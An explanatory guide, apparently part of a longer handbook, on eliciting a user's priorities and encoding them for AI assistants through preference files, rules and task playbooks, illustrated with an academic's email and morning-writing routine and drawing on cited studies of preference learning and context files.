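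Subjects were poor judges of whether their choices or their prompt described them better. When they had to hand over one of the two, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. So if Dana feels sure that she can explain herself, that is weak evidence that she can.

The rules in the prompt and the examples led Claude to different predictions on a quarter of decisions. When Claude had both, it followed the prompt in 67% of those cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. The same rules and examples could therefore produce different behaviour in two products when the rules conflict with the examples.

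### From lotteries to mornings

People who struggle to explain their attitude to risk may well struggle to explain what deserves their attention, so the general finding probably applies to priorities too. The numbers may not apply, because every lottery has the same few features, all visible, and the later pairs were close variations on the earlier ones. Dana's messages differ in sender, subject, history and timing, and much of what makes a message important isn't written in it.

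Her exceptions are also rare. If 8 of 200 messages deserve to interrupt her, 13 messages drawn at random would include none of them nearly 60% of the time. A model that learned from those 13 could conclude that nothing should ever interrupt Dana. But she can write "the school may always interrupt me" in a few seconds, even if the school hasn't been in touch for months. Writing works well for short, definite exceptions, while choices are more useful for borderline cases, such as how serious a request from the dean's office must be to interrupt her morning.

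### What people believe about their own email

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied which emails people want AI to help with. They had GPT-5 write 16 email scenarios for an imaginary project manager, covering every combination of four factors: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, important or less important sender, and routine or novel request. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs and picked the email in each pair that they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

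On average, participants ranked urgency first, but urgency had almost no correlation with which emails they picked, while the effort of writing a reply had a correlation of 0.60. The researchers then tried to predict all 750 choices with simple weighted scores. Weights based on the rankings, with 40% on urgency and 30% on effort, predicted 57.7% correctly, and equal weights predicted 58.9%. Weights based on behaviour, with nothing on urgency and 55% on effort, predicted 61.3%.

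The evidence is weaker than the complete inversion of people's preferences that Lai and colleagues describe. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so participants ranked the two almost equally, and the 40–30 weighting turned a near tie into a clear lead. The gap between 57.7% and 61.3% is 27 choices out of 750. The behavioural weights also came from the study's own comparisons, which probably makes them look better than they are.

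A more useful result is that people cited urgency in 20% of the explanations they wrote while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid a hard piece of writing. If they are right, Dana will give better answers about a particular message while she is deciding what to do with it than about email in general. The study can't show whether urgency matters to her when she decides what to read, because it looked at when people want help with a reply, which is a different decision.

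### Letting the model ask

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), questions from a model worked better than prompts written by users in six of ten settings, and yes-or-no questions worked better in every setting. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding.

Much depends on whether the model asks about the right things. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 models on ten sets of reasoning problems, with 10,000 combinations of a problem and a simulated user. Each user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon to use or how much reassurance to offer. A model answered in three conditions: knowing nothing about the user, after a conversation of up to five turns in which it could ask questions, and with the full list of preferences. Li and colleagues scored how well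 each answer fitted the preferences and then worked out how much of the possible improvement the questions had achieved:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score after asking} - \text{score knowing nothing}}{\text{score with full list} - \text{score knowing nothing}}$$

If a generic answer scores 3 and an answer based on the full list scores 4, an answer that scores 3.2 after the model asks questions gets 20. An answer that scores 2.8 gets −20, which means the user would have been better off if the model hadn't asked.

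Of the 210 pairings of a model with a problem set, 61 scored below zero, and the best scored only 40. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better, but when the researchers made models ask two, four or eight questions, the extra questions made answers fit worse on mathematical and scientific problems, although they helped on social ones.

Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences, since 3.4 of the 5.1 points were lost even when the models had the full list.

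These results probably understate how well interviews can work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated users only answered questions literally, whereas Dana could mention the school without being asked. The preferences also concerned style, so the study provides little evidence about whether models can ask useful questions about priorities. Even a good interviewer will miss an exception if neither side thinks of it. One remedy is to base the questions on real messages, for example by showing Dana two and asking which she would rather see first.

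### Inferring a preference and acting on it

When an assistant gets Dana's morning wrong after seeing her past choices, it may have failed to work out what she wanted, or it may have worked this out but failed to act on it. *Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, separates these failures with a benchmark of 290 preferences about household tasks in a simulated home. A model sees three records of someone's past behaviour and then receives a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new setting. It has to find the relevant preference and plan the steps.

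The main experiments covered rules about handling and placing things (for example, perishables go in the fridge) and rules about order (for example, clean the surfaces before putting anything on them). Xu and colleagues measured error as the number of steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. The figures below are for GPT-5.5, which worked from written logs instead of video.

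| How GPT-5.5 planned | Error, handling and placing | Error, order |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the past behaviour | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| Stated the preference it had inferred, then planned | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Received the correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |
| *Average length of a correct plan* | *15.80* | *35.87* |

Giving the model the correct preference removed almost all of the error in handling and placing, so the model's main difficulty was inferring the preference. Having the model write the preference down first removed more than half of the error, even though this gave it no new information. For order, a good deal of error remained even with the correct preference, because the model had trouble planning a long sequence.

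The benchmark also scored whether a model could name the preference before planning. With the three records, GPT-5.5 named 92% of the handling and placing preferences and 78% of the order preferences. Without them, it named 82% of the handling and placing preferences but only 19% of the order preferences. A model can often use common sense to guess where someone keeps the milk, but it has little basis for guessing what they like to do first. "Writing before email" is a preference about order, so a model will probably guess it poorly without Dana's examples and much better with them.

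An assistant working from Dana's inbox would have a harder task in one respect, because it would have to find the relevant records among months of unrelated mail. Xu and colleagues gave each model those records.

### Turning corrections into rules

Dana will sometimes correct the assistant anyway, so collecting her corrections takes little extra effort. But she has to put up with each mistake first, and she can correct only the ones she notices. She won't correct the assistant for hiding a message she never learns about.

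In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) compared a model's draft with what the person had written and asked the model to express the difference as rules. They then trained a small model to produce such rules for new writing tasks. On emails from the Enron corpus, product reviews and magazine articles, human judges preferred text written with these rules to the large model's unaided text 84.5% of the time, and to text written from a few of the person's examples 73.4% of the time. Judges were almost evenly split between text written with these rules and text written with rules derived from the person's writing alone, so the comparison with a draft seems to have added little, at least for style.

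Corrections to priorities are harder to interpret because the same change can have several reasons. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that summarises users' edits to its plans, along with the circumstances of each edit. In its example, a user removes Tracy and Jack from an outreach plan but keeps others, including two faculty members. The user may want only faculty, or Tracy and Jack may be on holiday. Similarly, if Dana moves the dean's request to the bottom of her list, she may mean that the dean can always wait, that this request can wait, or that she has already sent the figures. The assistant can't tell which from one correction, so it needs to see more examples or ask her.

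In *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each correction and decides whether it should last beyond the current task. If so, the model extracts the behaviour the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions, and reconciles the result with existing rules. A rule stays inactive while its meaning is unclear.

The same work shows that a good rule can still fail to change behaviour. Zhou and colleagues took corrections from real sessions with coding agents and tested six models on 19 later tasks. The agents satisfied 31.6% of the users' preferences without rules and 55.0% with rules in plain language. When the rules also had explicit conditions and a program checked the work against them, the figure rose to 70.1%. In the larger main test, which used simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke preferences in 56.2% of checks on travel-planning tasks without memory and 12.6% with it.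 Many of the coding preferences were easy to verify, such as deleting temporary files before finishing, but nobody can check as mechanically whether a message deserved Dana's attention.

### Habits the user rejects

The main objection to learning from behaviour is that people do things they wish they didn't. Someone who answers every email within minutes may hate doing it, and an assistant that learns from that habit will help them do more of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

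They model a person as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one that looks ahead, and treat the second one's preferences as the person's own. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the person still has something to gain from the session. Each item also has a probability $p$ of drawing them straight into the next, whether or not they want to continue. If a useful item is worth $v$ on average and the time it takes is worth $W$, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

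$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Kleinberg and colleagues were thinking of posts and videos, but their arithmetic also applies to an inbox. Suppose Dana opens hers with $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. If nothing pulls her in ($p = 0$), she reads two messages on average and gains 4. If each message has a 75% chance of pulling her into the next, she reads five on average and gains 1. A log would show her reading two and a half times as much email, and an assistant that interpreted this as interest would give her more to read. Above $p = 0.8$, opening the inbox does her more harm than good, and the model predicts she will stop opening it.

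In the model, behaviour is still a good guide when few items have this pull and most are worth about the same. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using short surveys to check this. Surveys produce too little data to learn everything from, but they can show whether people who do more of something are happier for it. Dana could review thirty of last week's decisions and note whether she would make each one again. If she would repeat nearly all of them, the record is probably safe to learn from. If she made most of the decisions she regrets before noon, the record should leave out her morning decisions.

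One reply to the objection is that people's statements about their priorities are unreliable too. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11. The statements did carry some information, since people who said a quality mattered favoured models that others considered strong on it. But they didn't favour responses that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality.

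A weakness of the reply is that Chen and Zheng, Lai and colleagues, and Ellis and Huang all judge a statement by how well it predicts behaviour. Dana's rule about reading email at 16:00 would fail that test every time she gave in and read it at 9:30, even though she wants the assistant to follow the rule. Ellis and Huang acknowledge the problem. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the person favours the present over their own long-term wishes, and they leave such cases for future research.

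How well a model learns someone's priorities from their choices depends a lot on the kind of choice. The lottery subjects chose deliberately, with the details in front of them and money at stake, so their results give little support for learning from clicks. Dana's considered verdicts on saved messages are closer to those choices than her clicks are. They are also more specific than a general statement. She may still get some wrong, for instance by giving the verdicts of the person she would like to be. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people often form preferences by reflecting on them, and that a guided conversation can help. For Dana, that means revising her first answers when she sees what they would lead to.

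### Drafting the rules from choices

No study cited here has tested the following procedure as a whole on someone's daily priorities. It starts from considered choices, has the model put them into words, and leaves the final decision to Dana.

1. Dana writes down her firm exceptions and anything she wants to change about her own habits. She does this before seeing the model's draft, because people tend to drift towards a model's suggestions.
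2. She collects thirty or forty decisions from the inbox labels she hasn't set aside for testing. She includes every rare exception and plenty of close calls, since the obvious cases teach the model least.
3. A strong model reads her notes and the decisions and drafts the rules. For each rule it says when it applies, what the exceptions are and which decisions support it. It also lists any decisions that the rules don't explain.
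4. The model asks about those unexplained decisions and about any conflict between her notes and her choices. Short questions about actual messages work best, such as "Would you have wanted to see this one if it had arrived at ten?"
5. Dana corrects the draft. She deletes rules that describe her accurately but that she doesn't want to live by, and narrows rules that the model has stretched too far. If the draft says that she "responds promptly to senior colleagues", she may recognise the habit and strike it out.
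6. The model applies the corrected rules to the same decisions, and Dana looks at the ones it still gets wrong. She changes a rule only if the rule caused the mistake, because rewording won't help when the model has misread a message.

Her priorities will change, but she shouldn't have to repeat all this every month. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that tracks how often its rules lead to wrong decisions and uses that rate to decide whether to ask the user for more information. Dana could do the same by leaving the rules alone until her corrections become frequent, then going back to step 4 with the recent mistakes.

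## Writing a preference file

Dana has corrected the rules that a model drafted from her decisions. She can now put them in a *preference file*, which states a user's standing priorities. The user writes or approves the file, and the product loads it into the assistant's context window in every session.

### Where the file goes

In a chat product, the preference file is usually a box in the settings. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's version custom instructions. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says the text applies to all chats and can run to 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans or 5,000 on the others. The page contradicts itself about whether an edit affects existing conversations, and OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) mentions only new ones, so Dana should open a new chat after each change. Mistral's *Set custom instructions* states that edits affect only new tasks.

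Claude has two such boxes. Profile preferences apply to every conversation on the account, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, while project instructions apply only to chats in one project. Dana's rule about mornings belongs in the profile, because she could open any conversation at 8:45.

Coding agents, which are programs that read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer, load preferences from ordinary text files. Anthropic's Claude Code reads files named CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's Codex reads files named AGENTS.md, a format that other coding agents also use. Some people connect a coding agent to their mail and calendar and use it as a personal assistant.

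At the start of each session, Claude Code loads any file from the user's organisation, then the user's own file, then the project's, and finally the user's private notes on that project. The contents arrive as a user message after the system prompt, much as if Dana had typed them. Anthropic describes them as context and doesn't guarantee that Claude will comply, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. If two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. For organisation-wide instructions, Anthropic warns that Claude may not reliably follow either of two conflicting rules.

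Codex builds its instructions once per run, so an edit takes effect only after a restart. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex reads the user's global file first, then those in the project's folders from the top down. Later text overrides earlier text, and Codex stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words. According to Mintlify's guide to the format, a request typed in the chat overrides the file.

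If an assistant breaks a rule, Dana should first check that the rule was loaded, because a rule that was never loaded has the same effect as one the model didn't follow. In Claude Code, `/memory` lists the loaded files. For Codex, OpenAI suggests asking it to summarise its current instructions. Claude Code reads an AGENTS.md file only if a CLAUDE.md file imports or links to it, and users commonly miss this.

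### What to put in it

Anthropic advises adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and OpenAI's *Customization* gives similar advice about repeated feedback. That works when the mistakes do little harm, but missing a message from the school could be serious, so Dana should mention the school in her file from the start.

Ranking preferences settles conflicts that a list of likes leaves open. Dana likes uninterrupted mornings and also likes to be helpful to colleagues, but the assistant can't work out from those two facts what to do when the dean's office writes at 8:45. If Dana's file instead has the ranking "Writing before meetings, meetings before email", the assistant can work out that it should hold the dean's message, and that it should suggest an afternoon slot when someone proposes a meeting at ten.

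Dana should name the people who can interrupt her and say where to find their addresses. "Important people can interrupt me" leaves the assistant to decide who is important, which is the judgement she is trying to correct. She should also limit any exception that is too broad. For example, "the school" is too broad if it lets in the newsletter.

The file should also say how bad each kind of error is. Lucca's cost formula compared one missed email with $c$ useless tasks, and Dana can make the same comparison with needless interruptions. Suppose a message has probability $p$ of being urgent. If the assistant holds it, the expected cost is $pc$. If it interrupts her, the expected cost is $1-p$. Interrupting is therefore better when

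$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If Dana would accept a hundred needless interruptions to avoid missing one urgent message about her child ($c = 100$), the assistant should interrupt her whenever the chance of urgency is above 1%. The threshold is about 9% for a student at $c = 10$ and 67% for a conference organiser at $c = 0.5$. A language model probably won't do this calculation, and its probability estimates may be poor, but it can at least learn from the numbers that the threshold depends on the sender, which it can't learn from "Use your judgement".

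A reason helps the assistant handle cases that the rule doesn't mention. If it knows that the school is allowed to interrupt because Dana's child may have nobody else to turn to, it can work out that a message from the childminder may matter too. But it may also use a reason to justify breaking the rule. If it is told only that Dana hates losing her train of thought, it might decide that a two-minute request won't do much harm. The file should therefore give both the rule and the reason.

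Some messages will still be unclear, and the file should say what to do with them, because otherwise the assistant will fall back on its default. The best instruction is usually the action that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong. If an unclear message might be about Dana's child, the assistant should show her the sender and one line, and otherwise it should wait.

Priorities change, but instructions in these products don't expire on their own. Anthropic recommends reviewing the files periodically and removing outdated lines. Dana can put a date in the file and ask for a reminder, but this works only if the assistant has access to today's date. For a short change, such as a week of grant deadlines, Codex users can add a file named AGENTS.override.md, which replaces the usual file in the same folder until they delete it.

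### A rule, a description or an example

Dana could express the same priority in at least three ways:

- As a rule: "Hold email until 16:00 unless it comes from my students or the school."
- As a description: "I write best in the morning, and once I've seen a request I find it hard to get back to what I was doing."
- As an example: "The finance office wanted a form by noon. You held it until 16:00, and that was right."

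Dana can check the rule against any message, and a stranger would usually apply it as she would. But it gives the wrong answer whenever something urgent comes from a sender she forgot. The description applies to more situations, including phone calls and meeting requests, but doesn't specify how urgent a message must be to justify an interruption, so the model will use its own threshold. The example shows where the threshold lies in one case but, like a single correction, doesn't show which feature of the case mattered.

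Rules, descriptions and examples have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them, using a rule for the decision, a short description for the reason, and an example for a close call. All three have to agree, because Ellis and Huang found that when rules and examples conflict, some models follow the rule and others follow the example.

### Dana's file

Dana's complete file is about 1,150 characters long, which fits within ChatGPT's limit for free users:

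1. On weekdays before 16:00, put my writing first, meetings second and email last.
2. Until 16:00, don't show me email or tell me how much there is, except under lines 3 and 8.
3. Interrupt me for my doctoral students, Ines and Farid, and for my child's school.
4. Their addresses are in my contacts under "Interrupt".
5. School newsletters can wait. So can other people's deadlines: when the finance office wanted a form by noon, 16:00 was fine.
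6. I'd accept a hundred needless interruptions to avoid missing one urgent message about my child, and ten for a student. For anyone else, I'd rather reply late than be interrupted.
7. Reason: once I've read a request I can't get back to my paragraph, and little in my inbox gets worse by 16:00. My child and students may have nobody else to turn to.
8. If my child or a student might need me before 16:00, show me the sender and one line. If you're unsure about anything else, hold it and list it first at 16:00.
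9. If I ask for my inbox early, ask once whether I mean to set this aside, then do what I say.
10. These rules run to 18 December 2026. After that, keep following them but ask me to review them.

A vague version might read "I value deep work. Please help me focus on what matters." Three emails show the difference.

At 8:45 the dean's office asks for figures by noon. The vague version doesn't specify whether the dean's requests take priority. A model could reasonably suggest sending the figures first, to clear the way for deep work, and Dana would lose her paragraph just as she did without a file. Under the full version, the request counts as someone else's deadline and waits until 16:00. Dana has to be willing to accept that the assistant can't even warn her that noon is approaching, because the warning would be the interruption she asked it to prevent.

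The journal then sends Dana a reminder about her late review. Reviewing a paper takes long, quiet concentration, so a model could count it as deep work and give it the whole morning. Line 5 says to hold the message, but a model might treat the review as "my writing" under line 1, because Dana writes it. If that happened, she could change the phrase to "my own papers".

At 11:20 another parent, who isn't in Dana's contacts, writes that she is ill and can't collect the children at 15:15. The vague version would probably work well, since most models would already treat the message as urgent. In the full version, line 3 doesn't apply because the message isn't from the school, but the model would still bring it to Dana's attention because of the reason in line 7 and the instruction in line 8. With only the first five lines, the model would hold the message until 16:00, when Dana's child would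 have been waiting for 45 minutes. A precise rule can therefore do worse than a vague one if it gives the model no way to handle cases the user didn't foresee.

A model may not follow the lines in a preference file as intended. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions, its *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* warned that the product might overlook an instruction or apply it when the user hadn't intended it to. That warning applied to an early test version, but both failures remain possible.

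### Whether more text helps

The best evidence on whether it helps to keep adding to a preference file comes from programming, where developers write context files that describe a project and how to work on it.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Each project had a context file written by its developers, averaging 641 words. Each model attempted every task once without a context file, once with a file that a model had generated using the product's recommended command, and once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests. The table gives the success rate, the average number of steps (such as running a command or editing a file) and the average cost per task. The bottom row averages the four models.

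| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, 40.7 steps, $1.15 | 65.2%, 46.5 steps, $1.33 | 70.3%, 45.3 steps, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, 12.1 steps, $0.38 | 68.1%, 13.1 steps, $0.57 | 68.1%, 13.6 steps, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, 40.6 steps, $0.18 | 50.7%, 46.9 steps, $0.20 | 55.8%, 46.6 steps, $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, 31.5 steps, $0.13 | 47.1%, 34.2 steps, $0.15 | 53.6%, 32.8 steps, $0.15 |
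| *Average* | *59.6%, 31.2 steps, $0.46* | *57.8%, 35.2 steps, $0.56* | *62.0%, 34.6 steps, $0.55* |

Neither kind of file reliably changed the success rate. The developers' files added 2.4 points on average, but a difference at least that large would arise about one time in five if the files had no effect. They beat the model-written files by 4.2 points, a gap less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.038). Both kinds raised costs by about a fifth. On another 300 tasks from popular projects, model-written files made no real difference to the success rate and raised costs by 20%.

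The agents responded to the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which helps to explain the extra cost, but the additional work didn't solve more tasks.

Much of the text seems to have been redundant. Most of the model-written files included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. The length of a file had no clear effect on success or cost, but removing the section on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success.

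*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times under each condition. The three conditions were no context file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open when needed.

| Model | No file | Full file in every prompt | Pages on demand |
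|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness and estimated that any difference was below 10 points for Claude and 15 for GPT-5.5. The study was so small that a true difference of 30 points would have reached significance only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also found that attempts that nearly passed had failed because the agent designed or connected the code badly, not because it lacked a fact about the project. A context file can't be expected to fix such failures of skill.

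The files may have changed how Claude worked. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the full file, and 1.67 times with pages on demand. Average working time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066 with the full file and 2,032 with pages on demand. This result is exploratory. It comes from one agent on one project, Khatri found it after the fact, and only three of the four tasks with usable counts showed the reduction.

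These studies are only indirect evidence about personal priorities. They measure whether an agent completes a task under a project's conventions, and the tests for success are the same with or without a file. For Dana, the right answer depends on what is in her file. An agent can often find a bug without a description of the project, but even a highly skilled agent couldn't infer that Ines may interrupt at ten and the dean may not. Dana's file could therefore change the assistant's decisions even if these studies find no effect on task success.

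The figures for `uv` are closer to Dana's situation because they concern a choice the agent could make either way, and one mention in a file had a very large effect on that choice. So the studies give her some reason to expect that an assistant will follow a definite instruction, and good reason to leave out anything it would do anyway or could look up.

### How many rules a model can follow

Longer files also contain more rules, and models miss more of them as the number grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the research, including IFScale, a 2025 test in which models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. Given 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. Some models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. With many instructions, the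 usual error was to leave one out.

The models in that test are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always the same, including ones that set the exact closing sentence and the number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked each essay, and the table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

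| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this decline is arithmetic. If a model obeys each rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, it obeys all $N$ with probability $p^N$. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays, which implies $p \approx 0.994$. At that rate it would have obeyed all 40 rules in 77% of essays, but it did so in 23.8%, which implies $p \approx 0.965$. So the model followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, even though the harder, fixed rules made up a smaller share of the longer lists.

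Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because an essay that broke one rule out of 80 counted as a failure. An assistant that follows 96% of Dana's rules may be quite useful to her. Every rule applied to every essay, but only a few of Dana's rules apply to any one message. On the other hand, judging whether a student needs help before 16:00 is much harder than checking for a banned word. None of the five models is its developer's largest, and stronger models may well cope with longer lists.

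Kutomanov proposes measuring how many rules a model can follow by giving it meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. It is a small, old model, so the figure isn't a limit for Dana's assistant. The halving is more informative, because it shows that how often the rules apply matters as well as how many there are.

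The layout of the file matters less than its length. Anthropic recommends headings and bullet points over dense paragraphs, but Eliav found no consistent advantage for either. The main exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose compliance rate with 40 rules was 18 percentage points lower when they were written as prose instead of plain lines. Putting the rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no detectable difference to Claude Sonnet 5. Short separate lines are still sensible because Dana can change one without disturbing the rest.

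A current model should be able to handle ten lines, but it receives other instructions too. The system prompt may contain dozens that Dana can't see, and saved notes add more. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, which is a high limit compared with Eliav's results if most of the lines are rules. Dana can shorten the file by leaving out general advice such as "be accurate", facts the assistant can look up in her calendar, and anything that matters for only one recurring job. The layout of her morning summary, for example, belongs in a playbook.

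## Writing a playbook for a recurring task

A *playbook* is a set of written instructions for one recurring task, which the assistant loads only when that task comes up. Dana needs one because some of her priorities apply only to a particular task. Her morning briefing should start with the calendar and end with email. That order doesn't help when she asks for help with an email reply at 16:15, because the draft needs to answer the question without committing one of her mornings.

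### Where a rule belongs

Dana can decide where to put a rule by asking how widely it holds.

| Where the rule holds | Where it goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In everything she does | Preference file | Writing comes before meetings, and meetings before email |
| In one recurring task | That task's playbook | Open the briefing with the calendar |
| Only for now | The current conversation, or a line with an end date | The grant report counts as my writing until Friday |

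*The Agent Knew I Was Going to a Wedding*, a post in the newsletter Playbooks & Priorities, describes what happens when a rule is missing or in the wrong place. The writer told ChatGPT about a wedding and asked for a packing list. It reminded her to pack heels but not her real wedding ring, which she wears only on formal occasions. She then stored the ring rule as a fact about herself, because a fact in one task's instructions doesn't come up in other tasks. She also warns that a rule about how to do a task may be too vague to work if it is stored among general facts.

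Some rules apply to several tasks. Dana's protected mornings, for example, affect her briefing, her scheduling and any reply that proposes a time to meet. A rule that two playbooks would need belongs in the preference file, because otherwise she has two copies and may update only one. A rule that would cause serious problems if missed also belongs there, because the preference file is present in every session, while a playbook may fail to open. The exception for the school should therefore stay in the preference file.

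### How a playbook reaches the model

The best-known format for playbooks is Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced and other companies' products also use. A *skill* is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. Anthropic's *Skills overview* says that Claude users need a Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise plan with code execution turned on to use skills.

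Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe how four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, load skills:

1. When a session starts, the program scans its skill folders.
2. It puts the name and description of each skill in the context window, but not the instructions.
3. The model compares the user's request with the descriptions and decides whether any skill applies.
4. If one does, the program loads that skill's full instructions.
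5. The model reads any scripts or reference files in the folder as it needs them.

Loading only each skill's description saves a lot of space. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 public skills and found that their instructions had a median length of about 1,200 tokens. Loading thirty skills of that length in full would take 36,000 tokens per session, compared with 1,500 for thirty descriptions if each takes 50 tokens.

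The saving depends on the model's judgement in step 3. The model may not open the playbook when Dana needs it, or may open it for the wrong task.

Li and colleagues measured the first error by giving agents suitable skills without mentioning them in the request. GPT-5.5 opened at least one of the skills in 99% of runs in Codex, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 46% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. The program mattered as well as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of runs in Google's Gemini CLI but in 54% in OpenHands.

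In those OpenHands runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 69% of tasks when it opened a skill. When it didn't, it solved about 34% (calculated from the published totals), the same as when it had no skills at all. The two sets of runs may have involved different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the results are what one would expect if an unopened skill does nothing.

Researchers have studied the second error less. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the right skill usually isn't the main obstacle, but they gave their agents only skills chosen for the task. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent in ordinary use must choose from a library of mostly irrelevant skills, and that loading the wrong one can be worse than loading none. They plan to compare no skill, a hand-picked skill and a full library on the same tasks, but have published only the design so far.

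Dana can reduce both errors by writing a better description. "Helps Dana with her day and her email" is so broad that the model might open the briefing playbook when she asks for help answering Farid, and recite her calendar. Li and colleagues advise making the description specific enough for the agent to match it immediately. Dana's could read: "Use when Dana says good morning or asks what today looks like, and for her 16:00 inbox summary. Don't use for writing replies or arranging a single meeting."

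She can also name the playbook when she asks for the briefing. Some assistants avoid the problem by attaching preferences to a named routine. For example, according to Town's *Memory* documentation, a routine automatically receives the user's general preferences and those for that routine whenever it runs.

### Dana's morning briefing

Dana's playbook relies on her preference file for the list of people who may interrupt her, so it doesn't repeat their names.

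1. Read my calendar. Tell me when my first fixed commitment starts and how long I have to write before it.
2. Give me today's writing goal from the last line of my writing log. If there isn't one, ask me. Don't take a goal from my email.
3. If a meeting leaves me less than 90 minutes to write, name it and offer to suggest an afternoon slot. If I'm teaching all morning, leave out the writing goal.
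4. Only now open my mail. For each message that my preference file allows to interrupt me, give the sender and one line. If there are none, say "No exceptions."
5. If a message says that my child is ill or hurt, put it above everything else.
6. Then stop. Use at most 80 words, and don't offer to go through my inbox.
7. At 16:00, list the messages you were unsure about, then the others, and give the number of unread messages last.
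8. Ask me about clashing commitments, messages that claim to be from the school but come from an unknown address, and anything that means sending, accepting or declining on my behalf.
9. If you can't read my calendar or mail, tell me which one and do the rest.

Steps 3 and 5 are decision points, step 6 is the stopping rule, and step 8 lists the cases Dana wants to decide herself. Step 4 includes "No exceptions" because silence could mean either that nothing urgent had arrived or that the assistant hadn't looked.

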